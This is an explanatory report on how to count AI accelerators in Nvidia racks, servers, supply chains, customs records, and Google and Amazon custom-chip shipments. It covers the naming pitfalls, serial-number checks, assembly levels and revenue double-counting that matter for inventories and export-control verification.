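A large AI model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so software splits it among several, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. On a baseboard, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry this traffic, and an H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second over them. Data for an accelerator in another server goes through a 400-gigabit network card, which sends only 50 gigabytes a second. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic among the eight accelerators on one baseboard.

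Nvidia could link at most eight accelerators in this way before the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 at twice the speed. Nvidia says this is 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but it counts both directions of NVLink traffic and only one of Ethernet traffic. Counting one direction for each gives a factor of 18.

The basic part of the rack is a board with one Grace host processor and two Blackwell accelerators. A compute tray holds two of these boards. According to Nvidia (2025), the rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, with two switch chips in each switch tray. The conversion is:

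- 18 trays × 2 boards = 36 boards
- 36 boards × 1 host processor = 36 host processors
- 36 boards × 2 accelerators = 72 accelerators
- 72 accelerators × 2 compute dies = 144 compute dies

Slides by Nvidia engineer Norton (2025) in *Case Study* show ten compute trays, then the nine switch trays, then the other eight compute trays. A metal bar at the back distributes direct current at about 50 volts, and pipes carry coolant to each tray. Liquid cools the accelerators and host processors, and fans cool the rest.

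Copper cables at the back connect every accelerator to every switch chip, so data can travel between any two accelerators through a single switch. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) calculate how many cables this takes. Each accelerator sends 7,200 gigabits a second and receives the same amount. One cable carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so each accelerator needs 36 cables to send and 36 to receive, and 72 accelerators need 5,184.

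Copper can carry signals this fast only over short distances, so the accelerators have to sit close together. Optical links reach further, but Patel and colleagues calculate that each rack would have needed 648 transceivers, which would have used 19.4 kilowatts and cost about $550,000 before Nvidia's mark-up. Without the switch trays and cables, a buyer would have 18 computers with four accelerators each, connected only by the slower network.

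Each compute tray still runs its own operating system, so an operator's software may list one rack as 18 servers. Someone used to older eight-accelerator servers might then multiply by eight and wrongly count 144 accelerators. The rack also has 144 compute dies, so a record that counts dies can seem to confirm the error.

Not every GB200 rack holds 72 accelerators. Nvidia also offered the NVL36x2, a pair of linked racks with 36 each, for buildings that could not power or cool the denser version. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most early customers to choose it. They also described a board with one host processor and one accelerator, which they thought mainly Meta would use, and a version with Intel or AMD-type host processors. Counting Grace host processors and doubling the number would therefore give the right accelerator count for the standard board, twice the right count for the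 one-to-one board, and zero for the version with Intel or AMD-type processors, which contains no Grace processors.

### Power per accelerator

Patel and colleagues estimated that a GB200 NVL72 draws at most 123.6 kilowatts, including the losses from converting the building's alternating current to direct current:

123.6 kW ÷ 72 = about 1.7 kW per accelerator.

The 18 compute trays account for 113.4 kilowatts of this, at 6.3 kilowatts each. Switch trays, conversion losses and smaller items make up the other 10 or so. Nvidia gives a total of approximately 120 kilowatts, also about 1.7 per accelerator. *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* (Mujtaba, 2025) reports from Norton's talk that each tray uses around 7 kilowatts. That figure is probably rounded up, because 18 trays would then use 126 kilowatts, more than the 120 Norton gives for the whole rack.

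The DGX H100 draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per accelerator. Its successor, the DGX B200, draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, according to Nvidia, or 1.8 per accelerator.

| Machine | Accelerators | Compute dies | Host processors | Maximum power | Power per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10.2 kW | 1.3 kW |
| DGX B200 server | 8 | 16 | 2 | 14.3 kW | 1.8 kW |
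| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 144 | 36 | 123.6 kW | 1.7 kW |
| GB200 NVL36x2, two racks | 72 | 144 | 36 | 132 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 144 | 36 | 180–220 kW | 2.5–3.1 kW |

These figures include a share of the host processors, fans and network cards inside the machine, so they are well above the rating of the accelerator alone. Eight H200 modules rated at 700 watts each total 5.6 kilowatts, little more than half of what a DGX H100 can draw. The figures exclude separate network and storage equipment and the building's cooling. They are also maximums, and a machine often draws less.

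Adding up the power supplies overstates how much power a server or rack uses, because some of them are backups. The DGX H100 has six supplies of 3.3 kilowatts each, or 19.8 kilowatts in total, but two are backups. A GB200 rack in Nvidia's configuration has eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each, or 264 kilowatts in total, but half are backups. Dividing 264 kilowatts by 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator would give about 155 accelerators in a rack that holds 72.

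Racks of older servers have no fixed number of accelerators. Patel and colleagues put the usual limit for an air-cooled H100 rack at about 40 kilowatts, which is enough to run three DGX H100s at full power and almost enough for four. Such a rack might hold 24 or 32 accelerators, depending on how cautious the operator is.

### Vera Rubin racks

Nvidia's next rack-scale system, Vera Rubin, is already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the system brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026.

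The conversion from racks to accelerators stays the same. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, count 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera host processors in a rack, and each accelerator again has two large compute dies. The number of switch chips doubles to 36. Nvidia offers no half-size version, so multiplying the number of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks by 72 is a safer way to count accelerators than it was for GB200.

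A rack's power use is less predictable. Chu and colleagues give an estimated range of 180–220 kilowatts, partly because the operator can set each accelerator's power limit in software. The two default limits are 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and choosing the higher one raises the rack's consumption by about 20%.

The compute tray has also changed. It consists of separate modules that plug into a central circuit board, with no internal cables or fans. Huang said this cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. Taking a tray apart should also be easier, which would make it simpler to repair or to sell the parts separately.

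Some racks in a Vera Rubin installation contain no Rubin accelerators. The Decoder describes one with 256 Vera host processors for general computing. Another holds chips that Nvidia calls LPUs, which are based on designs by the start-up Groq and speed up part of the work of running a finished model. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, count 256 LPUs in each of these racks and report 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each LPU. That gives one LPU a TPP of 9,600, twice the 4,800 threshold in the US export rules, so an inventory should include LPUs. They need a separate line because they have no HBM.

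Nvidia plans to have partners deliver Vera Rubin systems in factory-built containers from early 2027. A customs officer would then need the container's equipment list to know how many racks are inside, since "one container" or "one system" would not show the number.

### What the number in a product name counts

The number after "NVL" is supposed to be the number of GPUs that NVLink connects, but Nvidia has not always counted each package as one GPU. In March 2025 it decided to count each compute die as a GPU, as Huang later did when he announced six million Blackwell GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) quotes Nvidia's explanation that "Blackwell was named wrong".

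Nvidia therefore named the coming Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 packages, the NVL144. SemiAnalysis predicted that people would constantly have to clarify what the number meant. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia changed the name back to NVL72 in late December 2025, shortly before the formal launch. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) suggests that the new way of counting departed too far from the earlier names.

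Rubin Ultra, a later version with four compute dies per package, makes this worse. Nvidia designed the Kyber rack to hold 144 of these packages. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the rack's 2025 name, NVL576, came from multiplying 144 packages by four dies. Since March 2026 Nvidia has called the Kyber rack NVL144 and used NVL576 for a group of eight racks with 72 packages each. It had already used the number 576 in 2024 for a very large GB200 system.

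| Name | Year of use | Accelerators | Compute dies | Racks with accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL576 | 2024 | 576 | 1,152 | 16 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | 144 | 576 | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2026 | 144 | 576 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2026 | 576 | 2,304 | 8 |

An "NVL144" mentioned in an article could therefore have 72 or 144 accelerators, depending on the article's date. The date and the product generation are usually enough to tell which. If they aren't, the number of trays is. A Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, while the Kyber prototype shown in March 2026 had 36 vertical trays with four each.

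The same confusion can affect power estimates. DatacenterDynamics reported in 2025 that a Kyber rack would use 600 kilowatts. Dividing that by 144 packages gives about 4.2 kilowatts per accelerator. Dividing it by the 576 in the name gives about 1.0, which would make Rubin Ultra look more energy-efficient than an H100.

Kyber may be delayed to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack, citing SemiAnalysis. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

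### Common counting errors

Consider a hypothetical site with ten GB200 NVL72 racks and 50 eight-accelerator B200 servers. Its storeroom contains four spare compute trays and one spare baseboard. The site has 720 + 400 = 1,120 accelerators installed and 16 + 8 = 24 in storage. These are some ways to get the installed number wrong:

| Error | How it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers taken for accelerators | The register lists 180 trays and 50 servers, and the reader takes each for one accelerator | 230 |
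| Trays taken for eight-accelerator servers | The reader multiplies all 230 entries by eight | 1,840 |
| Boards taken for servers | The reader multiplies the racks' 360 boards by eight and adds the 400 accelerators in servers | 3,280 |
| Dies taken for packages | The reader counts two for each accelerator | 2,240 |
| Spares taken for installed units | The reader includes the storeroom | 1,144 |

The spares are the least obvious problem. The site's owner has 1,144 accelerators including the spares, but the spares do no computing until someone installs them. Repairs complicate the count further. If the supplier replaced ten faulty accelerators under warranty and took the old ones back, it would have delivered 1,154 to a site that never had more than 1,144 at once. An inspector who compared deliveries with stock would find ten missing unless the supplier could show the returns.

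### Removable parts and their serial numbers

An accelerator package is soldered down, so removing it takes specialised equipment. Whatever carries the package is much easier to remove and resell:

| Part | How it can be separated | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | Desoldering | Electronic identifier with no matching label on the board |
| Module or PCIe card | Technicians detach it from the baseboard or slot | Printed serial number |
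| Eight-accelerator baseboard | Technicians lift it out of the server | Own serial number, plus one for each module |
| GB200 board | Technicians remove it from the tray | Printed serial number |
| Server or compute tray | It slides out of the rack | Own serial number |
| Rack | It usually moves as a whole | Chassis serial number |

Companies already trade several of these parts separately. Chu and colleagues write that many companies bought GB200 boards from Nvidia and built their own compute trays around them. A shipment of boards can therefore contain thousands of accelerators but no servers. For Rubin Ultra, Tom's Hardware speculates that Nvidia may sell complete trays instead.

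A compute tray on its own is less useful than a server because, to work at full speed, it needs direct current at about 50 volts, liquid cooling and the rack's switches. A buyer who could supply the power and cooling might still be content with the tray's four accelerators.

The rack's other parts can be identified too. Nvidia says that a switch tray reports its serial number, the rack's serial number and the tray's position. The cartridges that hold the copper cables also store a serial number and a manufacturing date, according to Nvidia (2025). An inspector could use these to check whether a rack still has its original parts.

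For the accelerators, the usual tool is nvidia-smi, a program that comes with Nvidia's driver. Lenovo's *GPU problems* shows its output for one accelerator in a rack with GB300s, the successor to the GB200. The Arch Linux copy of the program's manual defines the fields:

- The serial number matches the one printed on the board. Two accelerators on the same board could share it, so it is not safe to count accelerators by serial number alone.
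- The GPU UUID is unique to one accelerator and never changes, but no label on the board shows it.
- The chassis serial number identifies the rack.
- The slot number gives the tray's position among all the trays, while the tray index counts only compute trays.

The accelerator in Lenovo's example has slot number 26 and tray index 16. If the index starts at zero, this is the 17th compute tray. In Norton's layout, all nine switch trays come before the 17th compute tray, whichever end of the rack the numbering starts from. The slot number should therefore be 17 + 9 = 26, which matches Lenovo's example.

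An inspector can extend this check to the whole rack. Each of the 18 trays should report four accelerators, and all 72 UUIDs should be different. The tray indexes should run from 0 to 17 with none missing, and every tray should report the same chassis serial number. Sixty-eight UUIDs and a missing index would point to a tray that is switched off, faulty or gone, and someone would have to look in the slot to find out which. If an accelerator later turned up with the same UUID but a different chassis serial number, it would have moved to another rack.

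The program can list only accelerators that are running, so inspectors have to read the labels on spares in person. Its output is ordinary text that a dishonest operator could edit. Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity would be harder to fake, but comparing some of the reported serial numbers with the printed ones is an easy first test.

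## Finding out who assembled and sold a server

A serial number helps an investigator only if they know which firm to ask about it. A server often carries the brand of a company that didn't build it, and the builder may not know who has the machine now. Several firms may each know part of the server's history, depending on how much of the assembly each one did and who paid whom.

### The numbered assembly levels

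Server makers divide assembly into levels numbered L1 to L12, but only four come up often. The definitions below follow *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary entry by the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE. The last column adds the record that each level normally leaves.

| Level | Finished product | Main work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6 | Server without most of its chips | Fitting the motherboard, power supply and cooling parts into a chassis | Board serial numbers |
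| L10 | Complete server or compute tray | Adding processors, accelerators, memory and network cards, loading firmware, testing under load | List of the parts in each server |
| L11 | Complete rack | Installing servers and switches, connecting power, cables and coolant, testing the rack | List of the servers in each rack |
| L12 | Several linked racks | Connecting the racks and testing them as one cluster | Network plan and test results |

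The L10 list is usually the most valuable, because it connects each accelerator's serial number to a particular server.

GIGABYTE warns that what each level covers varies between manufacturers, and L6 seems to vary most. In GIGABYTE's glossary, an L6 machine may have no accelerators yet. Chu and colleagues use L6 for the assembly of circuit boards, and the boards in Nvidia's rack-scale systems already carry accelerators. An order for 1,000 "L6 units" could therefore mean 1,000 servers without accelerators or 1,000 boards carrying 2,000 accelerators.

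Wistron and Foxconn make most of the L6 boards for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to Chu and colleagues. More firms do the later levels of assembly. Wiwynn, an ODM, advertises L10 to L12 in *Rack Integration*, and Supermicro advertises liquid-cooled systems at L11 and L12 in *Brochure Rack Services*. GIGABYTE sells an L12 product with up to eight racks, 32 servers and 256 accelerators.

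The labels "ODM" and "OEM" do not reliably show what work a company does. AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined* (2024) gives Supermicro and Quanta as examples of what people mean by an ODM, while market researchers rank Supermicro among the branded OEMs. It is safer to ask a company which manufacturing levels it performed on a given machine.

L12 used to happen mostly in the customer's data centre, but some of it is moving to factories. Foxconn plans to mass-produce Nvidia's Vera Rubin containers in Texas, according to DIGITIMES's *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃* (2026). Nvidia's Dion Harris said in October that such a container holds a whole group of racks with its power equipment and storage, as Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026) reports. An L12 test record from a factory shows that a cluster existed but, unlike one from a data centre, does not show where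 the cluster ended up.

### Three routes to a buyer

Buyers can get the same accelerators in a DGX server from Nvidia, an OEM's server, or a server that an ODM builds to a hyperscaler's order. Contracts differ, so the table gives only the usual arrangements.

| | Nvidia DGX | OEM server | ODM-direct server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Nvidia, mostly through resellers | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec |
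| Who buys the accelerators | Nobody separately, since Nvidia sells the whole system | The OEM or its contract manufacturer | The ODM or the hyperscaler |
| Who holds title during assembly | Usually Nvidia | The OEM or its contract manufacturer | Whichever of the two bought them |
| Who knows the final customer | The reseller, and Nvidia through the support contract | The OEM if it sells directly, otherwise the reseller | The ODM |
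| Who handles the warranty | Nvidia | The OEM | The ODM and parts makers, often with the hyperscaler's own technicians |
| Who supplies firmware | Nvidia | The OEM, including Nvidia's firmware for the accelerators | Often the hyperscaler, again with Nvidia's for the accelerators |
| Where assembly takes place | Contract manufacturers' factories | The OEM's own or contract manufacturers' factories | The ODM's factories |

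When an OEM sells the server, Nvidia's sales records may list only the OEM or its manufacturer. Nvidia may still know the final customer, especially for large orders, because its staff often help design the cluster.

An ODM can either buy the accelerators and resell them inside the finished machine, or assemble the machine with accelerators that the hyperscaler has bought and lent to it, which is called consignment. Under consignment, the ODM handles the accelerators without owning them, so they would appear in its factory records but not in its purchase records.

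The first production Vera Rubin rack took the ODM-direct route. Ingrasys, a Foxconn subsidiary, assembled it and shipped it to Microsoft, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*輝達雙引擎發動！新一代產品價格翻倍 廣達、緯穎等業績將起飛*). Foxconn is also building its own AI data centre through another subsidiary, Visionbay.ai, so a delivery to a Foxconn company may be a sale to a final owner or a transfer to the next factory.

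A server's country of assembly is hard to guess from its brand. Harris said more than ten plants were working on Vera Rubin in Nvidia's collaboration with Foxconn. Wistron builds Vera Rubin mainly in Taiwan and expects to add a plant in Texas. Quanta has leased a building in Fremont, California, to make more AI servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達Vera CPU出貨…首批賣給Anthropic、OpenAI等 鴻海、廣達迎伺服器大單*.

### Tracing one machine

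An investigator who has found a server can work back along its route:

1. Read the label on the chassis, then the identity data in the management controller. The controller normally stores a manufacturer, part number and serial number for the chassis and the main boards.
2. Ask the company named on the chassis for the L10 parts list, and compare it with the accelerators actually inside.
3. Ask the same company who bought the server and where it went first.
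4. Ask each later buyer for its own invoice and delivery record until the trail reaches the present owner.
5. Compare the result with warranty claims, which usually include a serial number and an address.

Step 1 often identifies two manufacturers, because the chassis may carry Dell's name and the baseboard Nvidia's. Hyperscalers also tend to fit management modules of their own design, according to Chu and colleagues, so only the hyperscaler may be able to interpret the stored data. Someone with full control of a server can often rewrite that data.

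Warranty records are good evidence because an owner with a broken accelerator has a reason to give the right address. An owner who got the server illegally will probably pay a private repair shop instead, so if a large site makes no warranty claims, it might be worth asking why.

Traces most often fail at step 4. A distributor buys in bulk from an OEM and sells to resellers, who sell to users, and each may know only the next firm in line. OEMs commonly give a reseller a discount for registering a deal in advance under the customer's name. This gives the OEM a record of the final customer, but the name is only as reliable as the reseller. Diversion can start at this step, as US prosecutors allege it did in a case over Supermicro servers.

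Resellers can also assemble servers. The distributor TD Synnex owns Hyve Solutions, one of the firms Nvidia lists as building Vera Rubin systems. If a reseller adds accelerators to a server after buying it, the OEM's parts list will already be out of date when the server is delivered.

### Who sells the most servers

The research firm IDC publishes server revenue by seller each quarter. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) provides the most recent figures used here, for April to June 2026.

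| Seller | Revenue | Share | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | $22.2 billion | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Supermicro | $10.2 billion | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Lenovo | $8.4 billion | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| HPE | $5.9 billion | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| IEIT Systems (China) | $4.0 billion | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| ODM Direct | $89.7 billion | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| All others | $26.0 billion | 15.6% | 15.5% |

"ODM Direct" means custom machines that hyperscalers order from ODMs (Tom's Hardware). IDC emphasises that OEMs are taking share from ODM Direct, which is true over a year but not over the latest quarter. ODM Direct's share was 59.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) and 53.2% in the fourth (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). It fell to 50.2% at the start of 2026, according to IDC figures reproduced by IT-Online, and then rose to 53.9%. A few very large orders can probably move the share by several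 points.

These shares cover all servers, including ordinary ones with no accelerator. IDC's release doesn't give the ODM share of AI servers, but we can estimate a range from its totals. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion and those with other accelerators $27.5 billion, for a total of $114.9 billion, which leaves $51.4 billion for ordinary servers. Even if ODMs sold every ordinary server, the other $38.3 billion of their direct revenue came from accelerated ones, so ODM Direct had at least 33% of accelerated-server revenue. If all $89.7 billion of ODM Direct revenue came from accelerated servers, the share was 78%. This range is too wide to show which sales route carries most accelerators.

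Foxconn's chairman has claimed more than 40% of the AI server market for his group, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達VR平台帶旺台系鏈 挹注鴻海、廣達下半年營運*. IDC's table groups servers by seller, so it has no row for Foxconn, and a machine that Foxconn builds for an OEM would normally appear under the OEM's name. Foxconn's claim is about who builds the machines, so adding it to Dell's 13.4% would be a mistake.

Nvidia is not in the top five either. If IDC counts DGX sales as Nvidia's, they came to less than IEIT's $4.0 billion. The 2023 estimate was that servers packaged by Nvidia bring in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would now be more than $10 billion a quarter. Either that share has fallen a lot or IDC counts many of those servers as other firms' sales.

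Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of machines. GPU-server revenue rose 28.1% in a year while unit shipments fell 10.8%, because the average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Dividing $87.4 billion by $170,200 gives about 514,000 servers. Multiplying that by eight would overstate the number of accelerators, because an eight-accelerator server typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the average price suggests that many were smaller machines. IDC also classes a server as non-accelerated if the user adds the accelerator later.

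### How revenue counts the same accelerators several times

Suppose Nvidia sells an ODM boards with 7,200 accelerators, enough for 100 GB300 racks, for $320 million. The ODM builds the racks and sells them to an OEM for $399 million, and the OEM sells them to a neocloud for $440 million. The ODM's price is based on a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3.99 million a rack, reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達VR出貨 鴻海總動員…下半年業績可望順勢爆發*. The other two prices are invented.

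The three companies can truthfully report combined revenue of $1,159 million, although the neocloud spent only $440 million. The neocloud paid about $61,100 per accelerator, so dividing the combined revenue by that price would give nearly 19,000 accelerators instead of the 7,200 it bought.

One way to avoid this is to count revenue at a single step, such as Nvidia's sales or the final customers' purchases. Another is to add only what each firm charged on top of what it paid for the racks or boards, which gives $320 million + $79 million + $41 million = $440 million.

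Consignment lowers the revenue an ODM reports for a given set of racks. If a hyperscaler bought the same boards from Nvidia for $320 million and paid the ODM only for the rest, the ODM would report $79 million instead of $399 million. So if an ODM's revenue suddenly multiplies, it might have started buying the accelerators its customers used to buy, without assembling any more of them.

The number of accelerators implied by a sales figure also depends on the mix of product generations. Morgan Stanley put the price of a Vera Rubin rack at about $7.8 million, almost twice that of a GB300 rack, so $1 billion of sales would mean about 9,200 accelerators in Vera Rubin racks or 18,000 in GB300 racks.

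### Nvidia's growing role in assembly

In November 2025 the bank J.P. Morgan claimed that Nvidia would supply its partners with finished L10 compute trays for Vera Rubin, instead of leaving them to design and build their own. Tom's Hardware called the information unofficial. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) cites an estimate that the trays make up around 90% of a server's cost, which would leave partners with the rack, its power supplies and the final tests. Nvidia might also buy the cooling parts, chassis and cables that hyperscalers and their ODMs used to choose. Asked about this on an earnings call, Wistron said it was still doing the work and expected no major impact.

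Later evidence supports part of the claim. Chu and colleagues write that customers can change only the power-delivery module, one network module and the management modules in a Vera Rubin tray, and the replacements must fit Nvidia's dimensions. Nvidia also buys the host processors' memory itself. Many companies built their own Blackwell trays, but only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can automate the assembly of Vera Rubin trays. Smaller firms either order trays from those three or assemble them by hand.

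According to 聯合新聞網, Nvidia says robots do all the tray assembly and finish one tray a minute. At that rate, a line running 24 hours a day would make 1,440 trays, enough for 80 racks holding 5,760 accelerators in total. Nvidia's Harris credited Foxconn with automating the process, which suggests that Nvidia controls the design but depends on manufacturers for production.

None of this shows that Nvidia buys the finished trays and resells them, because an ODM could build a tray to Nvidia's exact design and still own it. Nvidia also describes the design as open. It plans to contribute the tray and rack to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs, and expects more than 50 partners to support them. More firms may make trays later, although they won't get a robotic production line or a supply of accelerators from a published design.

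The change makes some records easier to collect. For Blackwell, an investigator might have had to ask many manufacturers which accelerators went into which trays. For Vera Rubin, three companies should hold most of those records, though hand-assembled trays would be missing. If Nvidia did start selling finished trays, it should have a nearly complete record, including the first buyer of each tray.

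Finding the final customer will be about as hard as before, because many companies still assemble racks. In May, NVIDIA (2026) named 29 companies in full production of Vera Rubin systems. About ten of them mainly sell storage or software, which leaves roughly 19 that might build and sell racks. A tray maker's records could show which of these firms received an accelerator, but the investigator would then have to ask that firm who the customer was.

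### What customs codes can show

Customs statistics look like an independent check on all this, since every shipment across a border needs a code. Most countries use the Harmonized System, maintained by the World Customs Organization, whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. The codes were not designed for AI hardware, and the same accelerator changes code as it moves through assembly:

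| What crosses the border | Likely code | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers of all kinds |
| Module, card or baseboard | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Parts of computers, or other computer units |
| Server or compute tray | 8471.50 | Processing units |
| Complete rack | 8471.49 or 8471.50 | Computer systems, or processing units |
| Separate network switch | 8517.62 | Equipment that transmits or routes data |

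Code 8542.31 also covers the controller in a washing machine. Customs offices can classify the same board differently, so one country's exports of "parts" may not match another country's imports of them. Many countries record parts by weight, which gives no direct count.

Unit values help a little in estimating how many imported machines are AI servers, but the estimate depends heavily on the price assumed for each AI server. Suppose that a country imports 1,000 machines under 8471.50 for $100 million, and that ordinary servers cost $13,000 each, about IDC's average. If the AI servers cost $170,200 each, IDC's average for machines with GPUs, then 553 of the 1,000 are AI servers. If the AI servers are instead eight-accelerator machines at $400,000 each, there are only 225 of them, with 1,800 accelerators in total.

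Adding exports from several countries creates another double count. Suppose a factory in Taiwan sends 1,000 GB200 boards to Mexico as parts, and a factory there builds them into 500 trays and exports those to the United States as processing units. The two countries' exports add up to 4,000 accelerators, but only 2,000 exist. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports under either code doesn't remove the double count, because the boards arrived under one code and left under the other.

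Individual customs entries are much better evidence than published totals. They usually give the shipper, the consignee and a description of the goods, sometimes with the model name. Commercial data providers sell these entries for some countries. A US export declaration for controlled hardware also includes the hardware's export-control classification, such as 4A090 for computers that contain the most powerful chips. Officials can search for that classification, but public trade statistics leave it out.

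## Counting chips that cloud companies and Huawei design for their own systems

Google designs its own accelerators, specifies the racks that hold them and runs the data centres that house most of them. No server brand sells these machines, so there is no OEM invoice, reseller or list price. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators for their own use, and Huawei both uses its chips and sells them in China. To count any of these chips, an outsider needs either a supplier's accounts that include them or a statement from the company that designed them.

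### From Google's design to a TPU pod

Broadcom has Google's TPUs made at TSMC, and contract manufacturers then build them into trays and racks to Google's specification. Google installs the racks and links them into a pod, a group of TPUs on one dedicated network.

Google's seventh-generation TPU, called TPU v7 or Ironwood, comes in racks of 64, with four TPUs per tray. The largest Ironwood pod has 9,216 TPUs in 144 racks. Like Nvidia's rack names, the word "pod" doesn't reliably indicate how many chips a system has, because a pod of the previous model, the v6e, has at most 256 TPUs. Each Ironwood also has two compute dies, which Google's software lists as separate devices, so an inspector who counted the devices in a full pod would get 18,432, twice the number of TPUs.

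Broadcom is no longer Google's only TPU partner. TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design* reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, would handle the circuits that move data in and out of the chip. The "v7" in that report may not be Ironwood, which Broadcom supplies, because generation numbers can change before launch. Epoch AI notes that Ironwood used to be the v6p. According to TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike*, both partners have reportedly reserved more wafers, so a search for TPUs in a foundry's order book needs to cover both names.

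### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter and gives the rough share that comes from custom accelerators. It does not publish the number of TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that number in two stages, starting with what Google spent. For 2025:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue, including networking | $20 billion |
| Custom accelerators, at 65% of that | $13 billion |
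| Google's part, at about 90% of that | About $12 billion |

The second stage is the price. Epoch AI adds up what the dies, memory, packaging and board cost Broadcom, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

An Ironwood costs Broadcom roughly $5,000 to make. Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's margin is about 60%, which gives a price of $12,500, but it considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. $12 billion would buy 1.2 million Ironwoods at a 50% margin (a price of $10,000) or 840,000 at 65% ($14,300). One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would raise the count to 1.5 million.

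Most TPUs made in 2025 were older, cheaper models. At Epoch AI's price of $4,100 for a v6e, the same $12 billion would buy 2.9 million. The estimate therefore depends on when Google switched production between models, which Google doesn't announce. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about these switches and about Broadcom's margins. Its count of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. A v6e has more than four times the computing power of the v5e it replaced, so the date of that switch affects the estimate of computing power far more than the count of chips.

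The published figures look more exact than they are. For one early model, the v4i, Epoch AI lists 20,656 units in the last quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval from 12,558 to 31,242.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power. The estimate covers only Broadcom's shipments, so any TPUs that reach Google through MediaTek have to be added.

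Estimating Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder. In 2024 Broadcom's two main customers for custom accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom, so nearly all the rest could be assigned to Google. Broadcom has since begun shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Broadcom will also supply networking parts for Google's next racks. That networking revenue has to be subtracted before dividing by the price of a TPU to estimate the number of chips.

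### Trainium, MTIA and Maia

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium accelerator with help from Marvell, an American chip company, and Alchip, a Taiwanese one. Amazon does more of the design work itself than Google does, and its partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. The partners' accounts are therefore a poor guide to Trainium volumes, and Epoch AI has less confidence in its figures for Trainium than in its figures for any other designer's chips.

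Epoch AI instead used satellite images and statements by Amazon to estimate that two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total number of Trainium2s, it divided this figure by the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s (70–85%) and by Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s (60–90%). The highest shares give 1.03 ÷ 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 1.35 million chips, and the lowest give 1.03 ÷ 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 2.45 million.

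Epoch AI's first published estimate, in January 2026, was 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said that over 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. Either way, the estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. At 1.5 Trainium2s to one H100, 1.4 million are worth about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts had closely tracked the data centres that house these chips, so estimates for other designers that nobody has checked in this way may also be well off.

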